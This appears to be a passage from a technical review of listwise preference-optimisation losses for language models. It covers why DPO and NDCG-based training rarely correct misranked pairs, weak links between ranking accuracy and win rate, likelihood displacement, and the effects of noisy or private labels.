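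A perfect score isn't always possible, because training also keeps the model close to its reference. If a fraction f of raters prefers y_w to y_l, the exact optimum of DPO or of reinforcement learning satisfies

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (f/(1 − f))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, a 60% majority adds about 4.1 to the preferred response's lead in log-probability, and a 90% majority adds about 22. The optimum therefore leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model gives the worse response a larger lead than that. Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would reach on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair. The table shows the median over a range of β.

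| Model | Accuracy, total probability | Ideal | Accuracy, per-token average | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The first column is below chance (50%), and length is a likely reason. Raters tend to prefer the longer response, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Sensible training wouldn't make a good 200-token answer more probable than a mediocre 10-token one, so part of this shortfall isn't a failure. Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the models still do little better than chance.

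### Why wrong pairs stay wrong

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on AnthropicHH, with three random seeds each, and followed individual training pairs. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the model widened its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run that they plot, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially misranked by the time the validation loss was lowest.

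This happens because DPO scores responses relative to the reference model. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the worse response minus that for the better one. The better response becomes more probable only when the pair's loss falls below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.693 for c = 0, 0.313 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. For two 200-token responses, c = 50 is an average difference of only 0.25 per token. By the time training has closed a gap that large, DPO's gradient on the pair is about 1% of its initial size.

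The losses that approximate NDCG have the same problem when they use the same score. For a single pair, NeuralNDCG's gradient shrinks at the same exponential rate as DPO's once the better response scores higher. ApproxNDCG's gradient shrinks much sooner, so with Zhao and colleagues' settings it does little to correct a pair with a c of 10.

### Does accuracy go with win rate?

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at successive points in DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. Test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

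In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's part of the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2 and trained a model at each of nine values. Accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model's influence was strong. A model could in principle classify other people's answers very well and still write badly. They suspect that a model far from its reference has widened the margins between preferred and rejected answers at the expense of writing skills it learned in pre-training.

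The experiments used only one dataset and models that are now old, but they show that the correlation between how well a model ranks answers and how well it writes them can change sign within a single training run.

### Rank flips with PPA

Zhao and colleagues studied this question for NDCG by counting successful rank flips, in which training corrects a pair that the reference model's probabilities put in the wrong order. PPA produced more flips than DPO and LiPO-λ, including when all three losses had levelled off. Whether a pair flipped depended strongly on the reference model's probabilities, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' analysis.

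The number of pairs that training corrects can grow without any gain in accuracy. If the reference model's log-probability differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and training only adds random noise with the same spread, a quarter of the wrong pairs would become right and a quarter of the right pairs would become wrong. Showing that ranking accuracy has improved therefore requires subtracting the number of pairs that became wrong from the number that became right.

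Zhao and colleagues show the comparison as a plot and don't state its values or how much they vary between seeds. PPA's win rates were also close to those of the better pairwise losses, so any advantage it had in flips did not lead to a comparable advantage in its answers.

### NDCG and win rate along one run

Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen1.5 models with DRPO and measured NDCG, ranking accuracy and win rate at each saved checkpoint. They report these Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship.

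| Measures | 0.5B model | 1.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG and win rate | 0.952 | 0.844 |
| Ranking accuracy and win rate | 0.949 | 0.807 |
| NDCG and ranking accuracy | 0.994 | 0.977 |

They take the results as support for NDCG as a training target, and say it correlates more strongly with human preference win rates than the targets of existing methods do. But the win rates here come from a reward model, and the only other target compared is ranking accuracy. The published p-values imply about eight checkpoints per model, though one of them, 0.00084, looks like a misprint for 0.0084. With eight points, even a correlation of 0.952 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 0.99, so NDCG's lead of 0.003 over ranking accuracy is not evidence that it correlates more strongly.

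More checkpoints would not solve the main problem, which is that any two measures that improve during training correlate with each other. The numbers 1 to 8 and their square roots have a correlation of 0.99, so two curves that rise at different rates can match the figures in the table. A higher NDCG could be causing the higher win rate, or the model could be raising the probability of good answers in general, which would improve both. The list labels and the win rates also come from the same reward model, so its errors can raise both measures together.

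Chen and colleagues also found a positive correlation early in DPO training, but it later reversed. Comparing separate runs would be a more informative test. One could train models with different losses until they reach the same NDCG and check whether their win rates still differ, or train with one loss and stop at several levels of NDCG, holding the distance from the reference model fixed.

### When good answers become less likely

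There is also a gap in principle between ranking and writing. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the order, and therefore NDCG, unchanged:

NDCG(s_1 + t, …, s_K + t) = NDCG(s_1, …, s_K)

In the running example, the scores of A to D are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and NDCG is 0.941. If training changed the scores to −1.0, −1.3, −1.7 and −2.1, NDCG would rise to 1. But at β = 0.1, the best response, A, would go from 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model to about 1/22,000 as probable. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the list, and the loss contains no information about those answers.

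DPO, ListMLE and LiPO-λ also depend only on differences between scores, so their losses do not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Exceptions include the losses of Haldar and colleagues, which evaluate each response separately, and PRO, which adds a supervised term on the best response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when preferred responses become less probable although the preference loss is falling. It seems odd that this should happen, since every loss covered here pushes the best response's score up at the start of training. But training changes the model's parameters, which all responses share. Write G_w and G_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction G_w − G_l, which changes the preferred response's log-probability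 in proportion to

G_w · (G_w − G_l) = |G_w|² − G_w · G_l

If the gradients overlap enough, the second term exceeds the first, and the preferred response loses probability along with the rejected one. In a list, raising or lowering the probability of one response affects all the others, so sharply lowering the probability of a bad response can also lower that of a good response that resembles it.

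Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very simple setting, where the prompt is a statement and the model agrees or disagrees with a single token. They trained the model with DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
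|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The first case is harmless, because the model still agrees. In the others, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors inside the model, so the direction that separates them has little to do with disagreeing, and moving along it can raise the probability of "Yes".

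The same thing can happen with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored each training pair by the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two responses, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's representation. This score has the same form as the gradient expression above, with the sign reversed. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

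Their analysis covers pairwise losses, but it is also relevant to building lists for NDCG training. Two near-copies with nearly equal labels are fairly safe, because a moderately smoothed NDCG hardly pushes them apart. Two similar texts with very different labels are riskier, because NDCG gives the pair a large weight. An example is a correct solution and a copy with one wrong step that the grader marks down heavily. Detecting displacement requires tracking the log-probability of the best responses, since rank flips and NDCG curves only compare responses with one another.

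### Ordering by log-ratio or by probability

With the usual score, NDCG compares log-ratios, while ranking accuracy compares probabilities. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a chat model generates text from its probabilities, not from their ratio to a reference model's.

The ratio does, however, correct for features that make a text improbable under any model, such as length or rare names. It also fits the theory behind DPO, in which an answer's probability should rise relative to its starting value in proportion to its reward, so a better answer can remain less probable than a worse one.

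Zhou and colleagues share the concern of Chen and colleagues and build DRPO's score on the average log-probability per token, so a higher score means a higher probability for a response of a given length. If this base score alone decided the order, correcting the order of a pair would mean making the better response more probable per token than the worse one. The margin and running average in the Adaptive Rank Policy Score complicate this, but the loss no longer counts a pair as correct merely because the better response has improved relative to a frozen model.

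This solves only part of the problem. NDCG still depends only on differences, so all the per-token averages could fall together. Subtracting the running average doesn't prevent this, because it would fall too. Averaging over tokens also changes what the model learns to rank. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.9 ranks above a 50-token answer with an average of −1.0, even though the model is e⁴⁰ times as likely to generate the shorter one. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, which makes accuracy on that scale hard to interpret.

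### A discount made for readers

NDCG's discount suits a reader of search results, but a chat model gives only one answer. The average quality of that answer is

Σ_y π(y|x) · quality of y

This sum covers every possible answer, weighted by its probability. NDCG gives the response in fourth place 43% of the weight of the one in first, but if their log-probabilities differ by 10, the model would write the first about 22,000 times as often. To reflect how often the model writes each response, the discount should therefore drop almost to zero after first place. One could also argue for extra weight at the bottom of the ranking, since a harmful answer can do more damage than a mediocre one, and NDCG only gives a harmful answer a gain of zero.

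Zhou and colleagues defend the discount by arguing that people who rank answers also care most about the top of the list, so a metric that penalizes mistakes there more heavily fits human preferences. They add that a very steep discount would make the model ignore lower-ranked responses, while a very gentle one would barely penalize misplaced ones.

The first argument shows that the top ranks matter more, but not that a logarithm describes how much more. The second is stronger because it treats the discount as a training device. The model can learn from lower-ranked responses even if it should never write them, and PPA's results got worse when its loss counted only the top four of eight ranks.

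The logarithmic discount showed no clear advantage in experiments on DRPO's loss with the usual score, as with PPA and with DRPO's new score. Zhou and colleagues got win rates of 36.2% with 1/√r, 38.3% with the logarithm, 38.9% with 1/r and 38.0% with 1/r², each with an uncertainty of three to five points. One reason may be that, for PPA and ApproxNDCG, the discount affects the direction of training only after the scores have separated.

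### Errors in the labels

Better ranking can improve the answers only to the extent that the labels are right. Zhou and colleagues show an example list of eight replies to someone who wants to learn card tricks. The top reply, labeled 0.84, recommends videos, books and practice. The second, at 0.65, describes a "trick" that seems to work only by luck. The third, at 0.61, simply suggests reading books on magic. Many people would rank the third reply above the second.

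Swapping the second and third answers changes NDCG by 0.003, whereas swapping the first and last changes it by 0.22. Small grading errors therefore have little effect on training, as long as the temperature is not so low that near-ties dominate the gradient. But if a reward model overrates long or confident answers and ranks a bad one first, NDCG gives that error more weight than almost any other. The robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss addresses errors of this kind, but no NDCG loss covered here has an equivalent.

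Disagreement between raters is harder to fix, because there may be no single right order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of rater, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from pairwise comparisons alone, without information about who made them. The average weights each type by its number of users. Graded lists could help by recording how strongly each rater feels, but only if raters use the scale in the same way.

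Some label noise is deliberate. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* studies raters who add random errors to their judgements before sharing them, so that nobody can be sure of their real opinions. More detailed labels need more noise for the same protection. For a list of eight, the paper's sensitivity bounds, which set the amount of noise, are 64 for grades, 14 for a full ranking and 2 for labels that only separate the top half from the bottom. These bounds are conservative, but they imply that the grades NDCG needs require the most noise.

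The proposed method therefore releases only whether each answer is in the top or bottom half, and it uses the private ranking to decide where errors are most likely. At a privacy setting of ε = 1, standard randomised response gives every answer a 38% chance of the wrong label. By the paper's formula, the new method gives the best and worst answers a 27% chance and the middle two 46%, for an average of 36%. The new method raised the average win rate in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.2 points. With Qwen2-0.5B at ε = 1, the win rate was 52.9%, against 51.1% for randomised response and 60.8% without noise. With Mistral-7B, it was 85.3%, against 84.7% for randomised response and 87.1% without noise, so the larger model lost only 1.8 points to noise although more than a third of its labels were wrong.

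All these runs used KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, so they don't show how well an NDCG loss would work with noisy grades. The noise-free runs suggest how much the finer grades help. With Qwen2-0.5B, the same study reports an average of 61.4% for PPA, which used all the grades, and 60.8% for KTO, which used only the split into two halves. PPA was 5.4 points ahead according to ArmoRM, the reward model that had supplied the grades, but 1.5 points behind according to the other reward model. Some of what PPA learned from the finer grades may therefore have been preferences specific to ArmoRM.

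### Answers the model would not write

The responses in the lists mostly come from models other than the one being trained, as in the experiments of Zhao et al. and Zhou et al.

A long answer by another model may have a log-probability of −300 under the model being trained. Making it e¹⁰ times as probable raises that to −290, and the model will still never write it. Training on a list of such answers helps only because the same change in parameters also makes similar answers more likely, including some the model might actually write. How well this works depends on how similar the listed answers are to the model's own, which NDCG doesn't measure.

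The mismatch also grows during training. Even if the starting model wrote the listed responses, the trained model soon writes differently, and the order of the old responses becomes a poorer guide to the quality of the new ones. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to refresh the data with the model's current answers, and suggest doing so when win rate and ranking accuracy begin to diverge. Jin and colleagues refresh the data every round.
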